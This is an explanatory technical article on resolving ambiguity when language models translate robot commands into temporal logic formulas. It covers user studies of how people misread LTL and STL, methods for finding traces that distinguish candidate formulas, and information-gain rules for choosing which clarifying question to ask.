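# Turning differences between candidate task formulas into questions a user can answer

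## Why one command yields several formulas, and why users cannot simply pick one

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating how facts may change over time, such as what must always hold, what must happen eventually, and what has to wait for something else. Engineers have long used it to check hardware and software, and roboticists now also use it to tell planning and learning programs what a robot should do. Most people who instruct robots cannot write it, so they use ordinary sentences, and a translation program, now usually a large language model, turns each sentence into a formula. Often the sentence fits several formulas that allow different behaviour. Only the speaker knows which one is right, so the program has to ask a question that someone who does not read logic can answer.

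The most common version is linear temporal logic, or LTL. Its smallest pieces are atomic propositions, basic yes/no facts about one moment, such as "the robot is in the lab". A trace is a sequence of moments, each listing which atomic propositions are true. A formula accepts some traces and rejects the rest, and its meaning is nothing more than that division. Formulas join atomic propositions with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then), and with five temporal operators:

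| Operator | Name | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | p holds at the next moment |
| F p | eventually | p holds at least once, now or later |
| G p | always | p holds now and at every later moment |
| p U q | until | q holds at some point, and p holds at every moment before that |
| p W q | weak until | as U, except that q may never come, and then p holds throughout |

More exactly, a trace satisfies p U q when q holds at some moment j and p holds at every moment before j. The operator doesn't constrain p from j onwards. The weak version, p W q, means (p U q) ∨ G p. Traces in standard LTL run forever. The variant LTLf uses the same operators for traces that end, which suits a robot's errand. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues) explains that in LTLf, any condition that F or U requires to hold eventually must hold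 by the trace's last moment, and X p fails at that moment because there is no next one.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, and a formula can define the task. The designer labels each step of a run with atomic propositions, producing a finite trace of the kind *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (2026) describes, and gives the reward if the trace satisfies the formula. A wrong formula therefore rewards the wrong behaviour, which further training reinforces.

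### The running example

The command "Don't enter the lab until you have the badge" can be expressed with two atomic propositions. The proposition *lab* means the robot is in the lab now, and *badge* means it is holding the badge now. Four candidate formulas fit the wording more or less well.

- A = ¬lab U badge. The robot gets the badge at some point, and stays out of the lab at every moment before then.
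- B = ¬lab W badge. The robot stays out of the lab for as long as it has not yet had the badge. It may never get the badge, and then it never goes in.
- C = A ∧ F lab. The robot gets the badge, stays out until then, and does go into the lab at some point.
- D = G(lab → badge). Whenever the robot is in the lab, it is holding the badge at that moment.

A speaker could mean any of these. B is only a prohibition. A also requires the robot to fetch the badge. C explicitly requires the visit, which many listeners would take for granted. D is the security officer's reading, in which having held the badge an hour ago does not count.

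The four are related. C implies A, because C is A with a further condition attached. A implies B, because W accepts everything that U accepts and adds the traces on which the badge never comes. D also implies B, though this takes a little more work. Suppose D holds. If the robot never holds the badge, D keeps it out of the lab for good, and B accepts that. If it does hold the badge at some point, take the first such moment: before it there was no badge, so by D there was no lab either, and again B is satisfied. B is thus the most permissive of the four. None of these implications runs the other way, as a few behaviours make plain:

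| What the robot does | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never gets the badge, never enters | rejects | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Gets the badge, never enters | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Gets the badge, enters holding it | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Gets the badge, puts it down, enters without it | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Enters without ever having had the badge | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |

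These differences matter when the formula determines the robot's reward. If the speaker meant B but the program trains the robot on A, a robot that waits in the corridor gets no reward, although it has broken no rule, and training will teach it to go and find a badge. If the speaker meant D but the program trains the robot on A, a robot that picks up the badge, drops it at the door and walks in gets the full reward.

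Candidates like these come from the translation step. A program can give the sentence to several language models or sample one model repeatedly with more randomness, as Prasad, Austen and colleagues describe in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. It can also use beam search, which keeps several of the most probable outputs, not just the best. *Automating Requirements Formalization*, by Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), points out that some of the variety reflects real ambiguity in the sentence and some is model error. Before asking the user anything, the program merges candidates that accept exactly the same traces, which it can check with automata, as in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026). Merging can prevent a pointless question. For example, *nl2spec*, by Cosler, Hahn and colleagues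 (2023), presents "a holds until b holds or always a holds" as a sentence whose ambiguity a human must resolve, but the two obvious bracketings, (a U b) ∨ G a and a U (b ∨ G a), are both equivalent to a W b. The four lab formulas all remain after merging, since every pair differs in the table.

### What trained readers get wrong

The easiest way to handle four surviving formulas is to print them and let the user choose. Whether that could work depends on how well people read temporal logic. A fair amount of evidence on this now exists, most of it from people with far more training than an ordinary user.

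*Little Tricky Logic* (2022), by Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, grew out of a colloquium on robot planning that two of the researchers attended. The speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience, which knew some LTL, noticed. The team then ran four rounds of surveys over two years. The first round, with 90 students on an applied logic course, produced the questions, some of which the students wrote for one another. Later rounds put some of those questions to 57 students on the next year's course, 29 researchers who had met LTL before, and 11 students who reasoned aloud as they worked. Most questions concerned a simple panel with a red, a green and a blue light. A follow-up by an overlapping team added students of LTLf, people connected with a research symposium on finite-trace logics, and embedded-systems students who were new to the subject.

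| Respondents | Survey | Wrong when putting a formula into English | Wrong when writing a formula from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students | *Little Tricky Logic* | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | *Little Tricky Logic* | 15% | 28% |
| 11 logic students, thinking aloud | *Little Tricky Logic* | 24% | 47% |
| 22 LTLf students, 2023 | *Misconceptions* | 16% | 21% |
| 18 LTLf students, 2024 | *Misconceptions* | 16% | 25% |
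| 24 symposium respondents | *Misconceptions* | 20% | 34% |
| 31 beginners, textbook reading only | *Misconceptions* | 48% | 66% |
| 24 beginners, after one lecture | *Misconceptions* | 39% | 63% |

The question sets varied, so the rows can't be used to rank the groups against each other. The symposium respondents may also have hurried, because they had 15 minutes at the start of a conference. Someone choosing among candidates is reading rather than writing, so the relevant figures are the lower ones in the middle column, but even these are not low. People with real exposure to the logic got between a seventh and a quarter of their descriptions wrong, on formulas about three lights. Beginners, who are closer to the user of a household or warehouse robot, got at least two in five wrong.

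The kinds of error matter more here than the rates, because they concern the same points that separate one candidate from another. One such error is assuming an "always" that the formula does not state. The surveys asked people to describe Red → X X X Red, which requires only that if the red light is on at the first moment, it is on again three moments later. Many described it as a standing rule, as though the formula began with G. In the researchers' round, four of the five answers with that mistake were about this formula. When people wrote formulas themselves, leaving out a needed G was the most common error, and it appeared in at least one answer to every question. Suppose a translation program proposes lab → badge, having dropped the G from candidate D. A robot that starts in the corridor satisfies this formula whatever it does afterwards. A reader who supplies the missing "always" without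 noticing will see nothing wrong with the formula.

People misread "until" in two ways. Greenman and colleagues found that half of the 57 students, nine of the eleven who thought aloud and two of the researchers confused U with W, missing that U guarantees its second part. A and B differ only in that guarantee. Others believed that p U q requires p to stop when q begins. Under that reading, A would require the robot to be inside the lab at the moment it obtains the badge, which is stricter even than C. This mistake is understandable, because "until" in everyday English sometimes implies that the first condition stops and sometimes doesn't. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, contrast a robot that won't leave the dock until its battery is full, and may stay there afterwards, with a robot whose motor is on until it reaches its destination, where people expect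 the motor to go off.

An online tutor for linear temporal logic (LTL) sets a task close to picking a formula. In one of its two kinds of question, the learner sees an English sentence and chooses the matching formula from several options. The wrong options are the right formula altered to fit a known misconception, for instance with a G removed, so they resemble the close variants that a translation program produces. In *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues report that about 254 users had answered 2,261 questions by April 2025 and got 23.44% wrong, even though they had come to learn LTL. The implicit "always" accounted for 28.68% of the wrong answers, more than any other misconception. These figures pool both kinds of question, and the tutor steers learners towards their weak spots, so the percentages depend partly on which questions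 they were given.

### What people miss when they check a specification

To decide whether to accept a formula, a user must work out what it would let the robot do, as well as what it means. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with 62 adults, drawn from a volunteer pool of the general public and from formal-methods research groups. The formulas were in signal temporal logic (STL), which extends LTL with real-valued signals and time intervals. Each participant saw 30 of 60 cases, each showing a grid map of a capture-the-flag game and a specification that constrained the blue team's movements. Participants had to say whether the specification was valid (every plan that met it would win), invalid because no plan could meet it, or invalid because some plan that met it would lose. They received a bonus for each correct answer.

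Participants averaged 13.6 right out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were right on most valid specifications but wrong on most of those that allowed a loss, which are the ones a check is meant to catch. Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little (a rank correlation of 0.28 with the score). People felt almost as sure when they were wrong as when they were right, and the 13 participants who knew formal methods were highly confident either way.

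Siu and colleagues showed each specification as a raw formula, a decision tree, or indented English text with every symbol put into words. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the formats, although participants tended to prefer the text. The text kept the formula's structure, so a user who reads "not in the lab until badge" instead of ¬lab U badge still has to know which meaning of "until" applies.

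Requiring more effort from users did not clearly help either. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up with 55 participants, using a similar game and only two answers, valid or invalid. Some participants had to draw three winning routes that met the specification before they could call it valid, or one losing route before they could call it invalid. Accuracy was 62% for those who drew no routes, 66% for those who drew routes without feedback, and 67% for those whom the software told when a route broke the specification. The differences were not significant, and guessing would have given 50%. Without feedback, about a third of the routes people drew did not meet the specification.

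Participants in both validation experiments had a harder task than choosing between A and B. The specifications ran from 17 to 49 symbols in the earlier study and from 43 to 97 in the later one, and participants had to consider every plan that a specification allowed, so an accuracy of 45% or 65% does not predict how often a user would pick the wrong lab formula. The tendency to approve is more likely to carry over, because displaying one formula with the question "Is this what you meant?" encourages it. To avoid this, Siu and colleagues suggest showing several specifications and asking which one is valid, but they did not test the idea. It would not solve the reading problem, since a user who mistakes U for W cannot choose between A and B. The question has to be about what the robot does or what the command means in plain words.

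## Finding a behaviour on which two formulas disagree

Whether a question describes a difference or shows it, the program first needs a behaviour that one candidate accepts and another rejects. For two candidates φ and ψ, these are the traces that satisfy

(φ ∧ ¬ψ) ∨ (¬φ ∧ ψ).

The disagreement set of two formulas φ and ψ contains the traces that satisfy φ but not ψ and those that satisfy ψ but not φ. Each is called a distinguishing trace. If the set is empty, the formulas are equivalent and no question about behaviour can separate them.

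The expression above is itself a temporal formula, so the task is to find a trace that satisfies it or prove that none exists. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, show that this problem is PSPACE-complete for LTLf, as it is for LTL. The memory required grows polynomially with the length of the formulas, but every known algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case. Candidates for a single spoken command are usually short enough that this doesn't matter much.

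### The automaton method for finite traces

A deterministic finite automaton reads a trace one moment at a time, moving from its current state to exactly one next state each time. It accepts the trace if it ends in an accepting state. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent such automaton, and the method starts by building one for each candidate.

The automaton for A (¬lab U badge) needs three states. It starts in *waiting*. A moment with the badge takes it to *done*, a moment in the lab without the badge takes it to *broken*, and any other moment leaves it in *waiting*. It never leaves *done* or *broken*. Only *done* is accepting. The automaton for B (¬lab W badge) differs only in that it also accepts in *waiting*.

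Next, the program combines the two automata into a product, which runs both on the same trace. Each state of the product is a pair of states, one from each automaton, and is accepting when exactly one of the two is accepting. The product therefore accepts exactly the traces in the disagreement set.

The last step is a breadth-first search from the starting pair. The program tries every trace of one moment, then every trace of two, and so on, skipping pairs it has already visited. The first accepting pair it reaches gives a shortest distinguishing trace. If no accepting pair is reachable, the formulas are equivalent.

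With A and B, the two automata change state together, so the search can reach only three of the nine pairs: both waiting, both done, and both broken. The "both waiting" pair is accepting because B accepts there and A does not. A one-moment run in which the robot is outside the lab without the badge reaches this pair, so the witness is a robot that neither enters the lab nor gets the badge. No reachable pair has A accepting and B rejecting, which confirms that A implies B.

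A and D disagree in both directions. D, which is G(lab → badge), needs only two states, *fine* and *broken*, and moves to *broken* at the first moment in the lab without the badge. The search can reach four pairs:

| State of A, state of D | Shortest trace that leads there | A | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting, fine | stays outside without the badge | rejects | accepts |
| done, fine | has the badge | accepts | accepts |
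| broken, broken | is in the lab, never had the badge | rejects | rejects |
| done, broken | has the badge, then is in the lab without it | accepts | rejects |

A single search stops at the first row, with the waiting robot, and never reaches the robot that puts its badge down, which is the behaviour that would worry a security officer. It is safer to run two searches, one for φ ∧ ¬ψ and one for ¬φ ∧ ψ.

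Building the automata takes the most computation. The size of a deterministic automaton can be doubly exponential in the size of its formula. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026) includes benchmark families whose automata grow this fast. For one family, the translation produced 7,559 states before minimisation at a parameter value of only 3.

Formula progression avoids building the whole automaton. After each moment, the program rewrites the formula as what the rest of the trace must satisfy. A moment with the badge turns A into "true", a moment in the lab without it turns A into "false", and a moment with neither leaves A unchanged. Roy and Huang, in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, search breadth-first over pairs of rewritten formulas and build only the pairs they reach. The worst case is still doubly exponential, but their runs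 seldom came near it. Before searching, their program scans a stored pool of at most 5,000 traces, made up of every trace up to a certain length, and most comparisons ended at this step. With two propositions, as in the lab example, there are 1,364 traces of one to five moments. When they replaced progression with full automata, runs took at most 13% longer.

The choice between progression and automata matters more on harder formulas. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) compared them on a related task, checking a running system against an LTLf property. Progression handled 18% more benchmarks because the automaton method timed out on large formulas, but automata were about twice as fast where both finished.

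### Infinite traces and bounded searches

Because an infinite trace has no final state to check, a Büchi automaton accepts it if some run over it passes through accepting states infinitely often. To find a trace that ψ accepts and φ rejects, the program translates ψ and ¬φ into Büchi automata, builds a product automaton that accepts only the traces both accept, and searches it for a reachable loop that passes through an accepting state. This is the standard construction from model checking, the automatic verification of systems against temporal formulas. The automata need not be deterministic, because the program negates φ before translating it. The program then repeats the search with φ and ψ swapped.

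Duret-Lutz (2026), in *Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot*, shows the check in a few lines of Python, using the open-source library Spot. The example compares G(p → F q), "every p is followed by a q", with G p → F q, "if p always holds, q holds at some point". One distinguishing trace has neither p nor q at the first moment, p alone at the second, and no q after that. This trace satisfies the second formula because p does not always hold, but violates the first because no q follows the p at the second moment.

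Witnesses of this kind consist of a beginning and a part that repeats forever, which is awkward to show to a person. The infinite witness for A against B is a robot that waits in the corridor forever, but a finite clip of it looks the same as a clip of a robot that is about to fetch the badge. Finite traces avoid this problem, as long as the user can see that the errand is over.

So the program has to fix whether traces are finite or infinite before it compares formulas. On infinite traces, a robot that alternates forever between dock and hall satisfies "keep going back to the dock" (G F dock) but not "end up at the dock and stay" (F G dock). On finite traces, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, both formulas mean only that the condition holds at the last moment. A program working in LTLf would therefore merge them as equivalent and not ask the user to choose, although neither formula now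 requires repeated visits.

The third approach fixes a maximum length k and uses a solver. A SAT solver looks for values of true/false variables that satisfy a formula, and an SMT solver also handles numbers. The program creates one variable for each proposition at each moment and adds the constraint that the two task formulas disagree. For k = 1, A reduces to badge₀ and B to badge₀ ∨ ¬lab₀, so they differ only when both variables are false, which is the case of the waiting robot again. If the solver finds nothing at k = 1, the program tries k = 2, and so on.

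A bounded search that finds no distinguishing trace does not prove that the formulas are equivalent. Suppose one candidate requires the badge within ten moments and another within twelve. No trace of ten moments or fewer separates them, so a program that searches with k = 10 and treats a failed search as proof of equivalence will miss a real difference.

| Method | What it means to find nothing | When it fails |
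|---|---|---|
| Product of deterministic automata (finite traces) | The formulas are equivalent | Large formulas, whose automata are too big to build |
| Progression, breadth-first (finite traces) | Equivalent, if the search ran to the end | Large formulas with no short witness |
| Büchi product in both directions (infinite traces) | Equivalent, if both directions are empty | Large formulas; the witness may be hard to show |
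| SAT or SMT up to length k | No disagreement up to length k | Long witnesses, detailed worlds |

### Four ways two formulas can be related

The program can determine how two satisfiable candidates, φ and ψ, are related by searching for behaviours that satisfy φ ∧ ψ, φ ∧ ¬ψ and ¬φ ∧ ψ. This relation limits which questions the program can ask.

| Relation | Only φ accepts | Only ψ accepts | Both accept | Possible question |
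|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | nothing | nothing | some traces | None |
| φ contained in ψ | nothing | some traces | some traces | Is this extra behaviour acceptable? |
| Overlapping | some traces | some traces | some traces | Is this one acceptable? Is that one? |
| Disjoint | some traces | some traces | nothing | Which of these two did you mean? |

Among the four lab formulas, B contains the other three and A contains C. D overlaps with both A and C, so no pair is disjoint. Disjoint candidates tend to come from cruder mistakes, such as dropping a negation, which produces "enter the lab at some point" as an alternative to "never enter the lab".

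With containment, every witness is a behaviour that B accepts and A rejects, so the program cannot offer the user a choice between a behaviour that only A accepts and one that only B accepts. It can only show the waiting robot and ask whether that would be all right. The answer rules out A if it is "yes" and B if it is "no".

Overlapping candidates supply an example for each side, and asking the user to judge each example separately is safer than asking them to pick one. If the user meant B, both the waiting robot and the robot that puts down its badge are acceptable, so a forced choice between them would be arbitrary. An either/or question is safe only for disjoint candidates, where no single run could satisfy both, and even then the user may want neither.

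### The trace has to be possible

The search so far can combine atomic propositions in any way, including ways that cannot happen. The shortest trace that C accepts has one moment, in which the robot is already in the lab and holding the badge. If the robot starts in the corridor and the badge is at the front desk, a user will object that this can't happen. The program may record that objection as a rejection and discard C, even though the user has said nothing about what the command meant.

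To prevent this, the program adds a description of the world to the search. De Giacomo and Vardi show how to write one in LTLf for a planning problem. For each action, one formula states what must be true beforehand, another what the action changes, and a third that everything else stays the same. A further formula requires exactly one action per step. The program then looks for a trace that satisfies both this description and φ ∧ ¬ψ. Alternatively, it can use a map of the world's states during the search and follow only the moves it allows, as Roy and Huang do.

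Facts about the world can change how two formulas are related. Danas, Nelson and colleagues consider the command "avoid room 1 until you go to landmark 1" in *Formal Dialogue Model for Language Grounding Error Recovery*. The correct formula is ¬room1 U landmark1, but the translator also proposes ¬landmark1 U room1, which swaps the two places. In pure logic the formulas overlap, and each also accepts routes that the other rejects. In the researchers' map, however, landmark 1 is inside room 1, so every route that satisfies the correct formula also satisfies the wrong one, and a search for a route that only the correct formula accepts finds nothing. The formulas disagree only on routes where the robot enters the room somewhere other than at the landmark. If the landmark were deep inside the room, no route from outside would satisfy the correct formula, and a program that silently drops unsatisfiable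 candidates would drop the right one.

Two formulas can even become equivalent when the environment limits which events can occur. In a simulated taxi world, Roy and Huang found that "eventually deliver" and "eventually pick up, and after that deliver" agree on every possible sequence of events, because the taxi cannot deliver a passenger it has not picked up. Such equivalences are common. Roy and Huang's program, which starts from a very large pool of formulas, discarded about 300 rivals per run as equivalent in the simulated worlds, compared with 12 to 20 when any sequence of events was possible.

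If two formulas agree on every possible run, the program doesn't need to ask the user to choose between them for the current task, but a change in the world can make them disagree. Suppose the badge clips permanently to the robot's chassis. Once the robot has the badge, it can't lose it, so B and D allow the same runs. If someone later fits a gripper that can put the badge down, B allows the robot to enter the lab without it and D doesn't, but nobody has asked the user which is right. The program should therefore keep both formulas and the map under which they agreed, and compare them again when the map changes.

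Realistic worlds also tend to make witnesses longer, because the robot has to walk to the place where the difference shows. In Roy and Huang's environments, some formulas disagreed only on traces of 14 to 26 moments. Their search stopped after 30 actions and left any comparison that reached this limit undecided. Watching random runs instead of searching works poorly. In the same environments, 300 random runs exposed only 21 of 135 wrongly learned formulas.

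### Comparing ten candidates at once

A translator usually produces more than two candidate formulas. Danas and colleagues used beam search to keep the ten most probable formulas for each command. The correct formula was among the ten 98–99% of the time, while the single most probable formula was correct only 78–80% of the time. So for most of the translator's errors, the correct formula was still among the candidates, and a good question could have identified it. The remaining failures involved commands with more structure than the training data usually had, such as "go to landmark one without leaving green room".

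To compare the ten candidate formulas, the team extended Alloy, a tool that searches for a concrete example that satisfies a logical specification. Alloy normally treats every constraint as compulsory, but the extension adds soft constraints, which the solver satisfies if it can. For each candidate, the program looks for a route that fits it and as few of the others as possible. This takes one translation plus one solver run per candidate. Ten candidates took 3 to 20 seconds on an 8×8 grid when routes specified every square, and 1 to 2 seconds when routes listed only rooms and landmarks. The researchers expected typical times near the lower end because some candidates are ungrammatical and many are impossible or equivalent on the given map.

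They estimated from these figures and a separate user study that a robot could increase its share of correct formulas from about 80% to 94–99%. This is an extrapolation, because they measured the components one at a time and never ran the whole dialogue.

*NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) uses automata to compare several candidates. For each candidate, it builds one automaton for the traces that only that candidate accepts, and another for the traces that the candidate rejects but at least one rival accepts. It draws short witnesses from each automaton and selects a handful that together cover as many of its transitions as possible. The witnesses have up to five moments in most tests and up to ten for long legal texts. Language models, rather than users, then judge them.

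The lab formulas show why the second automaton is needed. B accepts every trace that the other three accept, and every trace B accepts is also accepted by A or D. No trace belongs to one candidate alone, so the first automaton is empty for all four. Optional constraints have a similar problem. The waiting robot's route fits B and as few of the others as possible, but it is also the best route for D, so a user who picks it rules out A and C without choosing between B and D. A translator that confuses U with W or adds an extra condition is likely to produce nested candidates, so a program that looks for one signature behaviour per formula will often need pairwise comparisons as well. A trace that splits the candidates into two groups can be more useful than one chosen to identify a single formula.

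### Changing the world to expose the difference

When two formulas agree on the current map, a program can also look for a different map where they disagree. LtlTalk, a system presented in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020), generates the world and the robot's behaviour together. Each world is a grid of wet and dry tiles with coloured shapes to pick up. The user types a command and demonstrates it once, and LtlTalk proposes formulas that fit both.

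In the LtlTalk example, the command is "take one red item" from the tile at (7, 4). Four candidates fit the demonstration: pick one red item there, pick one item of any colour, pick every red item, or pick every red item after crossing a wet tile. LtlTalk first shows a world with a single green triangle on the tile, and the robot takes it. The user rejects this, which eliminates "any colour". LtlTalk then shows a world with two red items, where the robot takes one and never touches water. The user accepts this, which leaves only "one red item".

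To build such a scene, LtlTalk gives an SMT solver the rules of the grid and the disagreement formula for its two top-ranked candidates. It also has the solver keep the trace as short as possible and the starting world as simple as possible. A simple world gives the user fewer unrelated things to object to.

Gavran and colleagues ran ten tasks five times each, with five initial candidates per run. LtlTalk recovered the intended formula in 38 of the 50 runs. Across all tasks, it used an average of 2.4 judgements per run. Without any judgements, the top-ranked candidate would have been right in only 15 runs. Most of the failures came from two tasks whose formulas were longer than the search allowed. Total waiting time averaged 9.6 seconds, nearly all of it for producing the candidates. Generating a distinguishing scene took less than a second. Computing all the scenes in advance raised the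 average wait for candidates to 70 seconds and caused ten timeouts, so the team went back to generating each scene when needed.

LtlTalk covers only tasks that require the robot to act, so it leaves out formulas like B, which a robot could satisfy by doing nothing. The question of whether the badge is compulsory, which separates A from B, could therefore never come up.

### Visible differences in signal temporal logic

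Because STL works with real values, a correct witness can be useless. Suppose one candidate requires the robot to stay more than 0.5 metres from a shelf, and another requires more than 0.6 metres. A run whose closest approach is 0.5999 metres separates them, but nobody watching it could tell that it breaks the stricter rule.

The remedy is to demand a margin. STL has a numerical measure called robustness, written ρ(φ, s), which indicates how far a signal s is from changing the verdict on φ. It is positive when s satisfies φ and negative when s violates it. For "always more than 0.5 metres away", it is the smallest distance minus 0.5. Instead of any s that satisfies φ and violates ψ, the program looks for one with

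ρ(φ, s) ≥ ε and ρ(ψ, s) ≤ −ε,

where ε is a difference the user can see, and then repeats the search with φ and ψ exchanged. In the shelf example the closest approach must lie between 0.5 + ε and 0.6 − ε, so the largest possible margin is 5 centimetres, at a distance of 0.55 metres. If the display can't make 5 centimetres visible, no choice of run will help, and the program has to state the distances in words.

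The behaviour needs a margin in time as well as in value. Suppose one candidate requires the robot to dock within 10 seconds and the other within 12. If a sensor switches abruptly from "not docked" to "docked" at 10.01 seconds, the behaviour can pass the test on values but miss the first deadline by an amount no one would notice. Docking at 11 seconds leaves a one-second margin from each deadline.

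Real-valued signals also require different search methods, because a signal has infinitely many possible values at every instant and the program cannot try them one by one as it does with true and false. Solvers usually work over a limited duration. POSTECH's *SMT-Based Model Checking for Signal Temporal Logic*, for example, describes bounded algorithms that turn a robust version of the checking problem into a first-order formula. Methods that sample time at fixed steps can also miss differences that fall between samples. A one-second grid, for instance, has no sample between deadlines of 10.2 and 10.8 seconds. If a search finds no difference, the formulas could still differ at a finer resolution, over a longer duration or by a smaller margin.

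## Choosing which difference to ask about

Four candidate formulas make six pairs, and a search can find a distinguishing trace for each pair. One answer usually settles several pairs, so the user doesn't need to see all six traces. The program needs a rule for choosing which trace to ask about first, because some traces settle more pairs than others, some are hard to judge, and some concern differences that hardly matter.

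### How much an answer is worth

Three behaviours from the lab example are enough to tell the four formulas apart:

- t1: the robot never gets the badge and never enters the lab. B and D accept this.
- t2: the robot gets the badge and never enters. A, B and D accept this.
- t3: the robot gets the badge, puts it down and enters without it. A, B and C accept this.

The program can ask the user whether each behaviour would be acceptable. Assume for now that one of the four formulas is the intended one and that the user never answers wrongly.

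The expected information gain of a question is the average amount by which its answer reduces the program's uncertainty. Entropy measures that uncertainty in bits. If candidate i has probability pᵢ of being the intended formula, then H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Four equally likely candidates give 2 bits, two give 1 bit, and a single remaining candidate gives 0. The expected gain of a question q is

EIG(q) = H(before) − Σₐ P(a) · H(after answer a),

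where the sum runs over the possible answers.

If the four candidates are equally likely, the initial uncertainty is 2 bits. Either answer about t1 leaves two candidates and 1 bit of uncertainty, so the gain is 1 bit. With t2, a "no" leaves only C, and a "yes", which has probability ¾, leaves three candidates and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty. On average, ¾ × 1.58 = 1.19 bits remain, so the gain is 0.81 bits. The gain for t3 is also 0.81 bits, because a "no" leaves only D.

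When answers are reliable, the gain is simpler to compute. It equals −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P), where P is the total probability of the candidates that accept the trace, and it peaks at 1 bit when P is one half.

If the program starts with t1, it always needs one more question, which is t3 if the user said "yes" and t2 if the user said "no". If it starts with t2, it may finish after that question, but it may also need all three.

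| Intended formula | Questions if t1 comes first | Questions if t2 comes first |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 2.25 |

Picking the best next question without looking further ahead doesn't always produce the shortest series. In *Asking Easy Questions*, a paper on robots that learn a person's preferences, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove that this step-by-step choice collects at least a share 1 − ε of the information in the best possible series if it may ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For 95% of the information, that is about three times as many. This is the worst case, and in the lab example the step-by-step choice is already the best one.

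### Unequal priors

The probabilities before any question, called priors, can change which question comes first. The table gives the gain in bits for four sets of priors.

| Priors for A, B, C, D | t1 | t2 | t3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.10, 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

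In the second row, the speaker probably wants the robot to visit the lab, according to the translator's output. Asking about t2 first tests that guess directly, and half the time the program is done after one question. It needs 1.8 questions on average, compared with 2 when it asks about t1 first. In the last row, the translator gives A a probability close to 1, so even the best question is expected to provide less than half a bit of information.

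In practice, a system must decide whether to trust a translator that gives one formula a probability near 1. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of prior in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, using a game of Twenty Questions in which a large language model had to guess an animal. Each round, the model proposed five yes/no questions and listed 20 animals that fitted the answers so far. It then worked out the answer to each question for each animal, and the program asked the question with the highest estimated gain. One version weighted the 20 animals equally, and the other used the probabilities the model assigned to them. After ten rounds, the researchers scored the model's ten ranked guesses by the position of the right animal, from 10 for first place to 0 if it was absent.

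| Guessing model | Equal weights | Model's own probabilities | Model asks one question of its own, with no selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 6.2 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.8 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 | 3.9 | 5.9 |

Equal weights worked best each time, and for two of the three models, using the model's own probabilities was worse than no selection. This may not carry over to translating commands. The researchers chose the 15 target animals arbitrarily, so a model could not predict which one was the target. A translator's ranking can contain information that equal weights would ignore. The top formula was usually right in the study by Danas and colleagues, though usually wrong in the LtlTalk experiments. Before using a translator's probabilities as priors, a developer should use commands with known meanings to check how often they are right. If the answers are reliable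 and the program keeps asking until one candidate remains, bad priors only add questions, but they do more damage when the program uses them to decide that no question is needed.

### Comparing pairs or splitting the whole set

LtlTalk, by Gavran and colleagues, compares its two likeliest candidates each time. PICK, by Prasad, Austen and colleagues, also generates its scenarios from pairs of candidates. Each answer removes at least one candidate, so n candidates need at most n − 1 questions. If the two likeliest lab formulas are A and C, LtlTalk's rule starts with t2, and the user may have to answer three questions.

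The alternative is to choose the trace that comes closest to dividing all the candidates in half. With equal priors, this maximises information gain. Kobalczyk and colleagues show that if answer a leaves nₐ of the n candidates, the expected remaining entropy is (1/n) Σ nₐ log nₐ, which is smallest when the groups are equal. If every question halves the set, about log₂ n questions are enough. For 16 candidates that is four questions, while the pairwise rule may take 15.

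Whether a trace can split the candidates in half depends on how they are related. Suppose 16 candidates require the robot to dock within 1, 2, 3, up to 16 seconds. Any run that satisfies one candidate also satisfies those with longer limits, and a run that docks after 8.5 seconds divides them eight to eight. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (2020), on program synthesis, illustrates the same structure with the problem of finding where a new number belongs in a sorted list with as few comparisons as possible. Suppose instead that each of the 16 candidates names a different room that the robot must visit first. No run satisfies two of them, so a "no" removes only one candidate and the worst case is 15 questions again. A multiple-choice question would suit that case better.

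Balanced splitting ranks questions by their worst-case answer rather than by the average over answers. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) compares three rules for choosing questions: remove as many programs as possible in the worst case, remove as many as possible on average, or pick at random. The worst-case rule gave the best trade-off between rounds of questions and computing time. The researchers found this somewhat surprising because the average-case rule had the advantage of using predicted probabilities. The finding is consistent with the Twenty Questions result.

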